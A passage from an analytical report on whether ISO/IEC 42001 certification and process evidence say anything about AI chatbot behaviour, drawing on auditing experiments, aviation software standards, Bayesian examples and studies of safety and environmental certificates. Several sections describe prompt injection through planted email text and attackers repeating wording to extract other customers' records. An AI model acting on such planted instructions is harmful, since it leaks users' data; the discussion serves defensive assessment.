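| 22 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| 5 August 2025 | Claude Opus 4.1 |
| 29 September 2025 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| 15 October 2025 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| 24 November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 |

If the auditors came earlier than they had to, say on 1 October, five of the models would already have been on sale and the other two would have followed within eight weeks. None of the seven had been released when Anthropic announced the certificate. The table also omits any changes a developer makes to the instructions, filters and tools around a model without renaming it.

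Certified clients must promptly tell the certification body about matters that may affect their management system's ability to meet the standard. The examples in ISO/IEC 17021-1 are changes of ownership, key staff, sites, scope and major processes. They do not include a new model, and a developer could reasonably decide that releasing one under an existing procedure changes nothing in the management system.

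A certifier would reply that the audit covers the procedure. If Anthropic has a sound process for testing models before release and follows it each time, the certificate is as relevant to the seventh model as to the first. Seven releases are also few enough for an auditor to check the records of every one. This is a good answer for claims 1 and 2, but it does not help a buyer who wants to know how Claude Opus 4.5 responds to prompt injection, because the certification audit took place before that model's release.

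### Who pays the auditor

The arithmetic so far holds only if auditors report what they find. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan tested whether they do in an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Certain industrial plants in Gujarat had to hire an auditor to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

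The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. For 233 of them, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers repeated some of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy. The other plants kept the usual system.

Under the usual system, auditors reported many readings just below the legal limit. They reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for airborne particles, but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as compliant when it was not. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same audit firms under both arrangements, so a lack of skill is an unlikely explanation. Plants under the new arrangement also reduced their pollution.

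The experiment combined several changes, so its results cannot show how much each contributed. A certification body that adopted only the fixed fee might see a much smaller improvement. But because plants were randomly assigned, differences between the two groups are unlikely to explain the result.

Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions in factories that supply international brands. Auditors recorded fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when a team member had audited the same factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

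These auditors were not randomly assigned, and nobody measured conditions in the factories a second time, so some of the pattern may reflect differences between factories. For example, a factory that pays for its own audit may be better run than one whose customer insists on paying. The Gujarat experiment, which does not have this weakness, points the same way and makes the payment finding more convincing.

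### The allegations against Delve

Delve is an American start-up that sells software for preparing for security and privacy audits. It advertised that AI agents could cut this work from weeks or months to days, and by January 2026 it claimed more than 1,000 customers. Customers can choose an auditor from Delve's network of audit firms; Delve does not issue SOC 2 reports or ISO certificates itself.

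On 18 March 2026, an anonymous author writing as DeepDelver accused the company Delve of faking compliance in an article titled *Delve* (2026). According to Sherry's *The Delve Scandal*, the article alleged that Delve had fabricated evidence of board meetings and tests that never took place, and that audit firms had approved reports without proper checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) reports that the allegations cover both SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Corporate Compliance Insights reports a further allegation that draft reports contained conclusions before clients had submitted any evidence. It also notes that Delve denies the allegations and that they remain unproven.

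Delve defends its templates as only starting points and says similar reports are to be expected when companies adopt the same controls. It said in *Response to Misleading Claims* that independent, licensed auditors test the controls and are solely responsible for the final reports. In *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*, its chief executive, Kaushik, blamed a malicious attacker who had bought the product under false pretences and stolen data. He also conceded that Delve had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". The company said it was removing some audit firms from its network, offering customers free repeat audits, and halting any automation that interacted with audits.

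A few facts do not depend on the anonymous author's word. Sherry reports that Kaushik confirmed a leak of audit material in December 2025 but assured customers that their reports were still valid. Wispr Flow, a customer, reviewed its own security after the article appeared and found gaps "between policy and implementation". Y Combinator, the start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed it from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026). None of this proves fabrication, but an audit of claim 2 should find gaps like Wispr Flow's.

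The accounting profession has since tightened its checks on SOC 2 work. American accounting firms have their work reviewed by other accountants, and Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* describes new advice to those reviewers from May 2026. The article does not mention Delve. Reviewers who see signs of trouble, such as implausibly short timelines, may compare several SOC 2 engagements, often about five. They look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and test procedures, which a reviewer could not detect from one file. Lema AI's *The Gap in AICPA Peer Review for New CPA Firms* points out that a new firm can sell reports before its first review takes place.

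### Safeguards in the certification rules

The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 audits deal most directly with conflicts of interest between advising and auditing. Under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a certification body may not market its audits as linked to a consultancy, or suggest that certification would be faster or cheaper with a particular consultant. ISO/IEC 42006 also bars certification bodies from outsourcing audits. A platform that writes a client's policies and then recommends an auditor would come close to breaking the ISO/IEC 17021-1 rule, though it is unclear whether selling software counts as consultancy.

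The requirements for training and experience address another problem that Short, Toffel and Hugill found. The clauses that NABCB reproduces do not address their finding about repeat visits. They do not require auditors to rotate, so the same person could audit the chatbot vendor every year. This has some advantages, since a returning auditor knows the systems and can tell whether the vendor kept last year's promises.

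The largest gap is that the client still chooses and pays the certification body, as the plants in Gujarat did with their auditors under the old system. The certification body does have to identify threats to its impartiality, document how it deals with them, and have someone other than the auditors make the certification decision. The risk of losing a valuable accreditation may also restrain it. No comparable experiment on ISO/IEC 42001 auditors appears to have been published, so the size of the problem in AI audits is unknown.

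The Gujarat auditors at least took their own measurements, which engineers could repeat. An ISO/IEC 42001 auditor mostly reads measurements that the client took. Staff from the accreditation body may watch an audit only if the client agrees beforehand, and watching an auditor read a test record does not show whether the record is accurate.

Repeating some of the vendor's tests would be closer to the Gujarat checks. An independent tester could pick 200 of the 2,000 attack attempts at random and rerun them on the same version of the chatbot. If the vendor's 4% figure were right, about eight should succeed, and twenty or more would succeed by chance in fewer than one in a thousand such checks. A result that high would give the auditor good reason to question the vendor's record. None of the clauses that NABCB reproduces requires such a check.

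## When evidence about a process supports a claim about behaviour

A company that makes carbon monoxide alarms can send a few samples of a new model to a laboratory, which measures how quickly they sound. If the samples pass, the company keeps using the same sensors and production setup, and occasionally checks an alarm from the line to make sure nothing has changed. Someone who buys the millionth alarm is relying on the test of those first samples and on the company's control of production since then.

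In this case, evidence about the process supports a claim about the product because consistent production lets a test result for one unit be applied to the others. Process evidence could not have replaced the test, since a factory with perfect control and no laboratory test might make alarms that all sound too late.

*Software for Dependable Systems* (2007), a US National Research Council study of how to certify software, explains why evidence about a process supports claims about manufactured goods better than claims about software. Most physical behaviour is continuous, so an alarm that sounds at a low and at a high concentration of gas will almost certainly sound at the concentrations in between. Software, however, can handle one input correctly and fail on another that is nearly identical. A factory also makes large numbers of identical items, whereas programmers rarely build the same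 thing twice, so evidence about one program seldom bears on the next. The committee accepted that a better process can lead to better software, but found the correlation too weak to count as evidence of dependability.

### Identical weights in a changing system

The point about identical items looks less serious for AI, because a vendor can copy a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, perfectly, while an alarm factory can't make its units exactly alike. The vendor can also compute a checksum, a short fingerprint of a file, to confirm that the weights on its servers match the ones that testers attacked.

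Besides the model's weights, the chatbot's behaviour depends on the system prompt (the vendor's standing instructions to the model), the tools and records it can reach, and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A vendor could reword the system prompt to make the chatbot friendlier, then connect it to the refund system, without changing the checksum of the weights. If the vendor rents its model from another company, that company's updates can also change the chatbot's behaviour.

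The National Research Council treats a modified system as new, because a local change can affect other parts of it. Its committee advised developers to re-examine their evidence and rerun their tests after every modification, though it hoped most of the evidence would be reusable.

Change control means recording, approving and checking each modification. Suppose testers attacked version 4.2 of the chatbot in March and the buyer signs a contract in June. With good change control, the vendor can list every component of version 4.2, show which ones have changed since, and show that testers repeated the relevant attacks after each change. The buyer then has reason to believe that the March result, an example of claim 3, applies to the chatbot on sale in June.

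In *Software Safety Arguments*, Weaver, McDermid and Kelly distinguish direct evidence, which shows that the software meets a safety goal, from backing evidence, which shows that the direct evidence is sound. Backing evidence might show, for example, that competent people produced the direct evidence and that it relates to the system as delivered. They expect a safety argument to need both, but give direct evidence more weight. Change control is backing evidence. A vendor with excellent change control but no attack tests could prove which version of its chatbot is on sale, but not how that version responds to attacks.

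### The dispute over aircraft software

Safety engineers have long argued about whether the way a team builds software can show how the software will behave. The best-known standard that relies on this kind of evidence is DO-178, which covers software in aircraft. The current edition, DO-178C, sets 71 objectives for the most critical software (Level A), 69 for Level B, 62 for Level C and 26 for Level D. A typical objective is that the team has reviewed the software's requirements. According to Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, none of the objectives directly measures how the software contributes to safety, or even whether it is correct.

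The obvious argument for the standard is its safety record. Daniels (2014), in *The Efficacy of DO-178B*, noted that more than 22,000 certified jets were in service and that nobody had attributed the loss of an aircraft in passenger service to a software failure. Daniels found this comforting but also surprising, because no public data showed why the standard worked. One published analysis of aircraft code had found no significant difference in anomaly rates between Level A and Level B code. The record has since worsened with the Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, in which flight-control software repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down in response to readings from one faulty sensor.

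Those crashes fit a pattern Daniels had already described, in which software correctly implements a requirement that proves unsafe in unforeseen circumstances. An Airbus A320 overran the runway at Warsaw in 1993 after its software delayed reverse thrust. The software was designed to wait until both main landing gears were compressed, as a sign that the aircraft was on the ground, but the aircraft was aquaplaning. The National Research Council observes that the software met its specification flawlessly. The chatbot's vendor could have the same problem if its specification covered helpful answers but not what a hostile customer might extract.

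Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, offered the strongest theory of how process evidence could be enough. They start from the observation that reviewers of finished aircraft software do not expect to find faults, and would doubt the whole development if they did. The purpose of all that checking must therefore be to raise confidence that the software has no dangerous faults at all. If *p* is the probability that it has none, and *f* is its chance of failing on each use if it does have one, then:

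probability of *n* uses without failure = *p* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *f*)ⁿ

Suppose *p* is 0.99 and *f* is one in 1,000. Over a million flights, the second term falls almost to zero, but the probability of no failure stays at 99% because fault-free software never fails.

Testing alone could not provide that assurance. In *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, Bertolino and Strigini (1998) considered a type of airliner that makes 3.6 million flights over its lifetime. Even if engineers could show that its software fails on only one flight in ten million, the chance of a lifetime without failure would be about 70%. At one failure in a million flights, it would be under 3%. Rushby and colleagues say that flight tests before certification might amount to 1,000 flights. They would still use those flights to guard against the possibility that the software has a fault, and would then extend their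 confidence about six months at a time as the fleet grows and accumulates flights.

The theory does not supply a value for *p*. Rushby and colleagues proposed estimating it by asking certifiers how many of 100 systems that met a given group of objectives would ever fail, or by counting failures among systems already in service. Bertolino and Strigini thought *p* could plausibly exceed 90% in a few cases, such as a very simple program that had been checked extensively, or a claim limited to one kind of failure that a mathematical proof rules out. They considered it negligible for large products such as popular word processors. It would be at least as hard to argue for a 99% chance that no message could make a general-purpose chatbot misbehave.

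Even those who defend process evidence in this dispute rely on evidence closer to the product than an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An aircraft developer has to show that it reviewed the requirements and tested the code of the particular program. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit may sample records from only a few of the AI products in its scope.

### The demand for direct evidence

Opponents of process evidence argue that nobody has shown the link between process and behaviour that it relies on. McDermid, a computer scientist at the University of York, questioned whether there is evidence that risk falls as the prescribed level of rigour rises, and discussed product-based evidence as an alternative. A National Research Council committee went further. It rejected the idea that a development method can by itself justify calling software "dependable", and put the burden of proof on the developer. It wanted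 developers to state explicitly which properties they claim, under what conditions and to what degree, and to support those claims in a dependability case, a structured argument from evidence about the system itself.

Jackson, in *A Direct Path To Dependable Software*, points to a radiation therapy machine in Panama that delivered fatal overdoses in 2001 although the US Food and Drug Administration had certified it. One failure cannot show that a certification scheme is useless, since even a good scheme will miss some faults. Jackson also complains more generally that the software industry collects almost no data on failures, so nobody can check whether the practices that certifiers require reduce them. The article draws heavily on the National Research Council study, so the two are not independent support.

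Neither wants developers to abandon process evidence. The National Research Council expects every dependability case to use some, for example to show that the software in use is the software that was tested. It also attributes much of DO-178B's benefit to the safety culture that the standard's strict requirements encourage. The council wants analysis of the design as well as testing, because no team can test more than a tiny fraction of a large system's possible inputs.

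Graydon and Holloway, both at NASA, found that the two sides were often not arguing about the same thing, because people mean at least four things when they say that a standard works. It may:

- limit the uncertainty in a claim about what the software will do;
- prevent or catch particular mistakes that have caused trouble before;
- make developers more competent, or keep incompetent ones out of the market;
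- give certifiers leverage to demand safer designs.

An AI management system could work in the last three senses and still leave the chatbot's buyer with little idea of how often the chatbot leaks. Because of its audit, a vendor might stop releasing untested versions, hire a security specialist and drop a risky feature. Each of these changes probably helps, but none of them measures the leak rate.

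Graydon and Holloway also explain why a good safety record is weak evidence for a standard. Careful developers may both follow the standard and write safe software, in which case their care rather than the standard would explain the safety. Several participants in the 2014 workshop on which their paper is based thought that the best teams would keep building acceptably safe software without the standards.

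McDermid (2014), in *Nothing is Certain but Doubt and Tests*, concluded that demonstrating a correlation between standards and accidents is infeasible because too much else varies, including engineers' skill and how each company interprets the text. McDermid suggested judging a standard by how much it reduces uncertainty about the software. Researchers could then check, first through expert review and then through experiments, whether its stricter levels reduce uncertainty more than its laxer ones, and McDermid expected some standards to fail this check.

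Later contributions have not settled the matter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* defends standards by criticising the statistics that might replace them. It argues that estimates of software failure rates rest on unwarranted assumptions and are too optimistic, and it objects to industry lobbying for critical software that follows no standard but has a long service history. Bishop accepts that tests before release cannot establish the safety levels that aircraft need, but argues that engineers can claim more if they account for outside safeguards and for the faults that developers correct after a failure reveals them. In February 2025, members of a system-safety mailing list were still debating the evidence that following a process leads to reliable code, in a thread called *Comparing reliability predictions with reality*.

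The sceptics have the stronger argument about what the evidence shows today. The aviation record is the best evidence that process works, but we cannot use it to separate the effect of the standard from the effects of culture, experience and conservative design, and a newly certified AI company may lack all three. This does not refute Rushby and colleagues, whose formula would hold for any software for which someone could justify a high value of *p*.

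*CEDAR-42001* (Surve, Shabtai and Elovici, 2026) reaches a conclusion about ISO/IEC 42001 close to the National Research Council's. It presents a method for getting more information from audit records for AI systems that control physical equipment, such as driverless vehicles. For each requirement, the method adds a judgement of how mature the practice is and whether that maturity is enough for the risk. In a trial on an invented fleet operator, 89.9% of the audit entries conformed to the standard, but only 34.3% of the conforming entries reached the method's highest category of assurance. That share ranged from 22.4% to 46.2% under other definitions of the category. The figures come from synthetic data and the researchers' own scoring scheme, so they illustrate the gap but do not measure it in real companies. The paper also states that even the enriched record does not measure how the deployed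 system behaves or how easily someone could exploit it.

### Three conditions for the inference

The alarm factory and the aircraft debate suggest that evidence about a process supports a claim about a product's behaviour only when the process has a known link to the property in question, the system stays the same, and the conditions of use are like those in which the link was established.

Evidence about a process is easiest to link to behaviour when the claim concerns a narrow property. Ladkin (2005) writes that companies which develop software by rigorous mathematical methods demonstrably eliminate whole classes of errors, but still cannot support claims of extremely low failure rates. A company's record on past projects can also help establish a link. Bloomfield and Guerra (2002) estimated how many faults would remain in a product at release by modelling development as a series of barriers,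 with each phase creating some faults and catching others. They had data on a wide range of past projects from a company that develops safety-critical systems. Bertolino and Strigini describe this sort of evidence as ideal but say that assessors seldom have it.

The need for similar conditions of use is easy to overlook because the software may not have changed. The guidance software for the Ariane 4 rocket was dependable, but engineers reused it in Ariane 5, where its assumptions about the flight no longer held, and the rocket was lost. Bertolino and Strigini point out that a single realistic test would have revealed the problem.

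#### What attackers change

A laboratory can test a carbon monoxide alarm at a few concentrations and expect the results to hold in people's homes, because the gas does not change in response to the alarm. Someone attacking an AI model deliberately chooses inputs outside what the vendor tested, which breaks the condition that use should resemble the assessment.

A failure rate measured on ordinary customers does not apply to someone who can choose the input. Suppose ordinary customers hold 50,000 conversations a month with the chatbot, and one conversation in a million contains wording that makes it reveal someone else's record. The vendor would see a leak about once every 20 months. An attacker who discovered the wording could make the same chatbot leak a record in every conversation, and could publish the wording for others to use.

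Prompt injection also weakens the assumption that the system is stable. An outsider can plant an instruction in an email, and the model may act on it as if the vendor had rewritten the prompt. The vendor's change log does not record that email because it covers only the vendor's own changes to the prompt, tools and filters. Change control cannot keep hostile text out, so the vendor needs evidence about how the chatbot treats it.

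Evidence about attackers also goes out of date. The National Research Council notes that software everyone had understood to be secure can become vulnerable when someone discovers a new class of vulnerability. Developers then need new tests or review methods, even if they have not changed the code. Unlike a gas alarm, which has to detect the same gas months after its test, an AI model may face a new kind of jailbreak published since it was tested.

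#### What training changes

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the line that decides whether a customer may see a record. A reviewer can trace that line back to a requirement, check it and ask the programmer to correct it. In a language model, the tendency to reveal or withhold a record comes from training, which adjusts an enormous number of weights at once, so there is no corresponding line to review. An auditor can confirm that the developer followed its training procedure, but the procedure alone does not determine what the model learned. The same procedure with different data may produce a model that responds differently to the same attack.

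This weakens the link between a process and the properties of what it produces. Mathematical methods and code review reduce errors because they act on something that people wrote and can inspect. For learned behaviour, a developer would mostly have to establish the link from results, by recording how many of the models produced by its process resisted attack.

Such a record would grow slowly. Anthropic released seven models between its certification and the deadline for its first surveillance audit. A developer whose process produced robust models only two times in three would still have about a 6% chance of producing seven in a row. The models also might not be comparable, because they would differ in size, training and purpose. A new style of attack could make the early results irrelevant.

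Vendors can avoid part of this problem by relying less on what the model learned. Suppose the database releases only the logged-in customer's records, whatever the chatbot requests. An attacker might still get the chatbot to request another customer's record, but the database would reject the request. The access check is short, ordinary code that reviewers can inspect and perhaps prove correct, so process evidence about it is valuable. This design follows the National Research Council's advice to make each critical property depend on one small component, or at most a few. It would not stop a prompt injection from sending the current user's own record elsewhere, or stop the chatbot from giving dangerous advice.

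### How much a certificate should change a buyer's mind

A piece of evidence helps the buyer to the extent that robust systems are more likely than fragile ones to have it. Bayes' rule uses that difference to update the probability that a system is robust. The numbers below are invented, and no published study appears to have measured the real ones.

In a hypothetical market of 1,000 chatbots, 200 are robust against a stated set of attackers and 800 are fragile. Certified firms made 90% of the robust chatbots and 80% of the fragile ones. In an attack test, 95% of the robust chatbots and 10% of the fragile ones pass.

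| What the buyer knows | Robust chatbots | Fragile chatbots | Probability of robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| The firm has a certificate | 180 | 640 | 22% |
| The firm has no certificate | 20 | 160 | 11% |
| The chatbot passed the test | 190 | 80 | 70% |
| Certificate and pass | 171 | 64 | 73% |

The certificate figure is 180 ÷ (180 + 640), or about 22%, and the test figure is 190 ÷ (190 + 80), or about 70%. The row for both assumes that certified firms' robust chatbots are no more likely to pass the test than other robust chatbots, and likewise for fragile ones.

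The certificate adds only two percentage points because most makers of fragile chatbots have one too. Its absence is more informative, lowering the probability from 20% to 11%. A buyer could therefore sensibly screen out uncertified vendors but give certification little weight when choosing among the rest.

The result depends on the gap between 90% and 80%. If only 30% of fragile chatbots came from certified firms, a certificate would raise the probability of robustness to 43%. Someone who believes that certification separates good vendors from bad ones is in effect claiming a gap of that size and would need evidence for it. The next section examines the nearest available evidence, which comes from older fields.

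Process evidence can do more for the buyer when it accompanies a test. Suppose the buyer knows that a version of the chatbot passed but is only 60% sure that the version on sale is the same. If it is not, the buyer treats it like any other chatbot on the market, with a 20% chance of being robust. The overall probability is then:

0.60 × 70.4% + 0.40 × 20% ≈ 50%

If sound change control makes the buyer 95% sure that the two versions match, the probability rises by 18 points to about 68%, compared with a rise of two points for the certificate alone. This probably overstates the gain, because a modified chatbot usually resembles its predecessor more than it resembles a random competitor. The calculation also assumes that the vendor's change control covers prompts, tools and filters as well as weights, which a buyer cannot tell from the certificate.

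### When the process requires a strong test

A defender of certification could reply that the example wrongly separates process from behaviour. If a vendor's process forbids releasing any chatbot that fails a demanding attack test, and an auditor has confirmed that the vendor follows the process, then the certificate is evidence that the chatbot passed.

The reply is correct for such a vendor. Suppose a scheme certified only chatbots that had passed the test in the example, but its auditors overlooked one failure in ten. Of the 800 fragile chatbots, 80 would pass and 72 more would be certified despite failing. Of the 200 robust ones, 190 would pass and one more would be certified despite failing. The probability that a certified chatbot was robust would be 191 ÷ 343, or about 56%. That is below the 70% for a buyer who sees a genuine pass directly, but far above 22%.

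The probability depends on the test, however. If 75% of fragile chatbots could also pass, it would be only 24%, even with auditors who never missed a failure. ISO/IEC 42001 leaves the attacks and the limit to each vendor, so a buyer cannot tell from the certificate which kind of test the vendor used. The vendor's own security team may have good reason to trust its process because it knows what the test involves, but it cannot give buyers the same confidence by showing them the certificate.

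For outsiders to use the process as evidence about the chatbot, the vendor would have to disclose at least:

- the rule for release, including the highest attack success rate it allows and what it counts as a success;
- who carried out the attacks, what access and how much time they had, and which kinds of attack they tried;
- the results for the version on sale, with the number of attempts and successes;
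- the prompt version, tools, filters and settings that were part of that test, and which changes lead to a new one;
- any release that went ahead despite a failure, and who approved it;
- whether the auditor read the vendor's test records, watched a test or repeated one.

A record of earlier releases would help most in showing whether the process produces the property. If 12 versions passed the vendor's test and customers or researchers later extracted records from four of them, a buyer would have a rough idea of how reliable a pass is. The National Research Council suggests that it can be reasonable to expect suppliers to disclose known defects, the rate at which people report new ones and the rate of repair. When the stakes are higher, it goes further and argues that patients should have access to information about how a potentially lethal medical device was evaluated, just as they do about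 the side effects of drugs.

The risk of helping attackers is a good reason for vendors to withhold the exact wording of an attack that still works, and perhaps the system prompt, but a poor reason to withhold the number of attempts, the success rate or the date of the test. An independent evaluator could examine the confidential material and publish its findings. Jackson sets a useful standard for this. A third party should be able to check the developer's argument with much less effort than it took to build, and should find every unproven assumption listed. For the chatbot, one such assumption would be that real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the testers were.

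## The record of certified organisations in older fields

For about two decades, researchers have studied whether organisations with management-system certificates have better outcomes than others, mostly by counting injuries and measuring pollution. If certified factories have fewer injuries, one possible reason is that safer factories are more likely to seek a certificate. Another is that the work of becoming certified made the factories safer.

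If mostly careful vendors seek certificates, a certificate helps the chatbot's buyer find a careful vendor, even if the audit changed nothing. Whether audits make vendors more careful matters more to a government considering compulsory certification, or to a buyer who asks its current vendor to get certified. If certificates only identify vendors that were already careful, requiring every vendor to hold one would stop certificates from helping buyers choose and would not improve any chatbot.

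To separate the effect of certification from differences that already existed, researchers compare changes over time. Suppose a factory had ten injuries a year before certification and seven afterwards, while a similar uncertified factory went from 12 to 11. Injuries fell by three at the certified factory and by one at the other, so the estimated effect of certification is two fewer injuries a year. Comparing only the later figures would give four, because it would include the gap of two that existed before certification. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It assumes that injuries at both factories would have changed by the same amount if neither had sought a certificate.

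### Workplace injuries

The strongest evidence in favour of certification concerns OHSAS 18001, a workplace health and safety management standard since replaced by ISO 45001. In *Do safety management system standards indicate safer operations?*, Viswanathan, Johnson and Toffel (2024) combined records from 1995 to 2016 from some of the world's largest certification bodies with US government data on injuries at individual workplaces. They matched certified workplaces with similar uncertified ones and estimated that certification reduced injury and illness cases by 20%, and cases that led to a job transfer or restricted duties by 24%. BSI's *Management standards and certification proven to significantly increase performance throughout an organisation* puts the number of certified workplaces in the study at roughly 300.

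Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022) also reports a selection effect. Workplaces that sought the certificate already had fewer cases than comparable workplaces, and each additional case was associated with a 21% lower probability of certification in the next two years.

The study leaves some doubt about the value of these certificates, although Bureau Veritas, which sells them, says it "eliminates all doubt". Matching accounts only for differences that the researchers can observe. If a workplace hired a new safety manager who both reduced injuries and applied for the certificate, the study would attribute the manager's results to the certificate. The US injury data also come from employers, and certified employers may record injuries differently.

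Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) reached a similar conclusion by another method in *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*. They found that safety at 211 listed US manufacturers was better after certification than they would have expected without it. The gains were larger at firms with complex operations where a fault in one step quickly affects the next. The firms in this study also chose to get certified, so it has the same weakness.

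ISO 9001 covers quality, but its procedures could also reduce accidents. *Quality Management and Job Quality* (Levine and Toffel, 2010) compared adopters with a matched control group in a sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business. Their injury rates fell slightly, according to the summary in *OHSAS 18001 certification and work accidents* (Heras-Saizarbitoria, Boiral and colleagues, 2019). Injury rates are available only for companies that stayed open. More of the control group closed, so the remaining companies in the two groups may no longer have been well matched.

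Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues found little benefit from OHSAS 18001 in Spain. They used a government survey of managers at 5,147 firms, 1,898 of which were certified.

| Accidents per 1,000 employees | Certified firms | Uncertified firms |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 54.3 | 62.4 |
| Serious | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| Fatal | 0.59 | 0.05 |

Only the difference in fatal accidents was statistically significant, and the certified firms had the higher rate. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the figures are averages of each firm's own rate. One death at a firm of ten people counts as 100 per 1,000, so a few such deaths could produce the whole difference.

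Industry also distorts the comparison. About 45% of construction firms had the certificate, and construction firms averaged 150 minor accidents per 1,000 employees. In public administration and education, 29% had the certificate and the average was 18. Comparing all certified firms with all uncertified ones therefore partly compares building sites with offices and schools. Within construction, certified firms had 105 minor accidents per 1,000 employees and uncertified firms had 186, but the certified firms were also larger. After the researchers accounted for industry and size, certified firms still had slightly fewer minor accidents, but certification, industry and size together explained less than 5% of the variation between firms. The survey did not follow firms over time, so it cannot show whether certification changed anything.

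The American and Spanish findings on selection could both be correct, though they seem to conflict. Construction firms may seek certificates more often than schools do, and among construction firms, the safest may seek them most. A buyer comparing two chatbot vendors is closer to the American situation, where similar organisations differ in whether they are certified.

The American data end before ISO published ISO 45001 in 2018. Viswanathan and colleagues call their results promising evidence that the new standard will also distinguish safer workplaces, but they did not test this.

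### Pollution and symbolic adoption

In *Covenants with weak swords*, Potoski and Prakash (2005) studied ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management, at more than 3,000 facilities that the US Clean Air Act treats as major sources of pollution. Certified facilities reduced their emissions more than uncertified ones did. This result had been uncertain because the standard has weak monitoring of its members and weak penalties for breaking the rules.

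In *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance*, a related study of about 3,700 US facilities, Potoski and Prakash found that joining ISO 14001 improved compliance with government regulations. They explain this by comparing the standard to a club whose members share its good reputation. This gives companies a reason to join, because one that reduces pollution on its own may get little credit for it. But facilities choose whether to join, and one that already plans to invest in cleaner equipment may get certified at the same time. The researchers would then have to separate the effect of the investment from the effect of the certificate.

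Other studies have found no relationship between ISO 14001 and environmental performance. Nemati, Zheng and Hu list four, published between 2005 and 2015, in *ISO 14001 Standard and Firms Environmental Performance*. They suggest that some heavy polluters may get certified to reduce public pressure and attract fewer inspections. If so, an average across all facilities could hide a benefit at some of them.

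In the 2019 version of their study, Nemati and colleagues examined toxic releases by US makers of transport equipment. They estimated the effect of ISO 14001 certification separately at different levels of pollution. To deal with selection into certification, they used an instrumental variable, which is something that makes a facility more likely to get certified but does not otherwise affect its pollution, so it works somewhat like a random draw. They concluded that encouraging large firms to adopt ISO 14001 might be an effective policy. That conclusion depends on the variable having no other link to pollution, which data alone cannot prove.

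One explanation for the mixed results is symbolic adoption, in which a company writes the procedures and passes the audit but works as before. Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues consider this a likely reason for their own weak findings on safety. They cite research finding that the benefits of ISO 9001 and ISO 14001 depended largely on how companies implemented the standards, especially on whether managers and employees took part. They also cite an earlier study of 3,658 European companies in which adoption of a similar environmental scheme was six times as intense in the industries with the worst environmental performance.

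Suppose half of the certified plants in an industry reduce their emissions by 20% and the other half change nothing. A study would correctly find an average reduction of 10%, which is perhaps a good reason for a government to support the standard. But someone choosing a single plant could not tell from its certificate whether it had reduced its emissions.

### Security breaches and attackers

Information security is closer to the chatbot buyer's problem than injuries or pollution are, but the estimates above do not show whether companies certified to ISO/IEC 27001 suffer fewer breaches. A separate study of that question would be harder to do well than a study of injuries.

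Data breaches are harder to count than workplace injuries because a company may never learn that someone copied its customer records. Suppose a group of 1,000 certified companies and a group of 1,000 uncertified ones each suffer 50 breaches a year. The certified companies detect 80% of theirs because they monitor their systems better, while the others detect 40%. A researcher would count 40 breaches in the certified group and 20 in the other, and might conclude that certification doubles the risk.

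Breaches are also rare for any one company. Suppose 5% of uncertified companies have a breach in a given year and certification lowers that to 4%, the same one-fifth reduction as in the American injury study. A researcher would need about 6,700 companies in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. The researcher would also have to check whether each breach happened within the scope of the certificate, which might cover one data centre but not the office where the attacker got in.

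Asking certified companies whether their security has improved would be easier, but Heras-Saizarbitoria and colleagues consider such self-reports less reliable than third-party data, because organisations tend to give answers that make them look successful. Anyone who gives a figure for the effect of ISO/IEC 27001 on breaches should be able to explain where the breach count came from and how they accounted for undetected breaches.

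Even a sound estimate for accidents would be hard to apply to attacks. Guarding a fifth of a factory's dangerous machines might prevent about a fifth of the accidents, because nobody is searching for the unguarded ones. But a burglar can get around locks on a fifth of a building's windows by using another window.

The same problem affects the chatbot. Suppose 4% of attempts to extract another customer's record succeed, and certification reduces that by a fifth, to 3.2%. Accidental leaks might also fall by a fifth, which would be worthwhile. But an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts would still have about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once, down from 98%.

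### Trust seals and adverse selection

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications*, compared a certificate with a behavioural test on a large scale. In the 2000s, websites could pay TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year to certify their privacy practices and let them display its seal. Edelman checked how sites treated visitors using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software gave each sign-up form a new email address and counted the messages that followed. The software also installed the programs that sites offered and scanned for spyware.

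The sample contained about half a million popular sites. Edelman also examined the privacy seal of BBBOnLine, a competitor with stricter entry requirements.

| Sites | Number | Rated untrustworthy | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the TRUSTe seal | 924 | 50 | 5.4% |
| Without the TRUSTe seal | 528,457 | 13,148 | 2.5% |
| With the BBBOnLine seal | 287 | 3 | 1.0% |
| Without the BBBOnLine seal | 529,094 | 13,196 | 2.5% |

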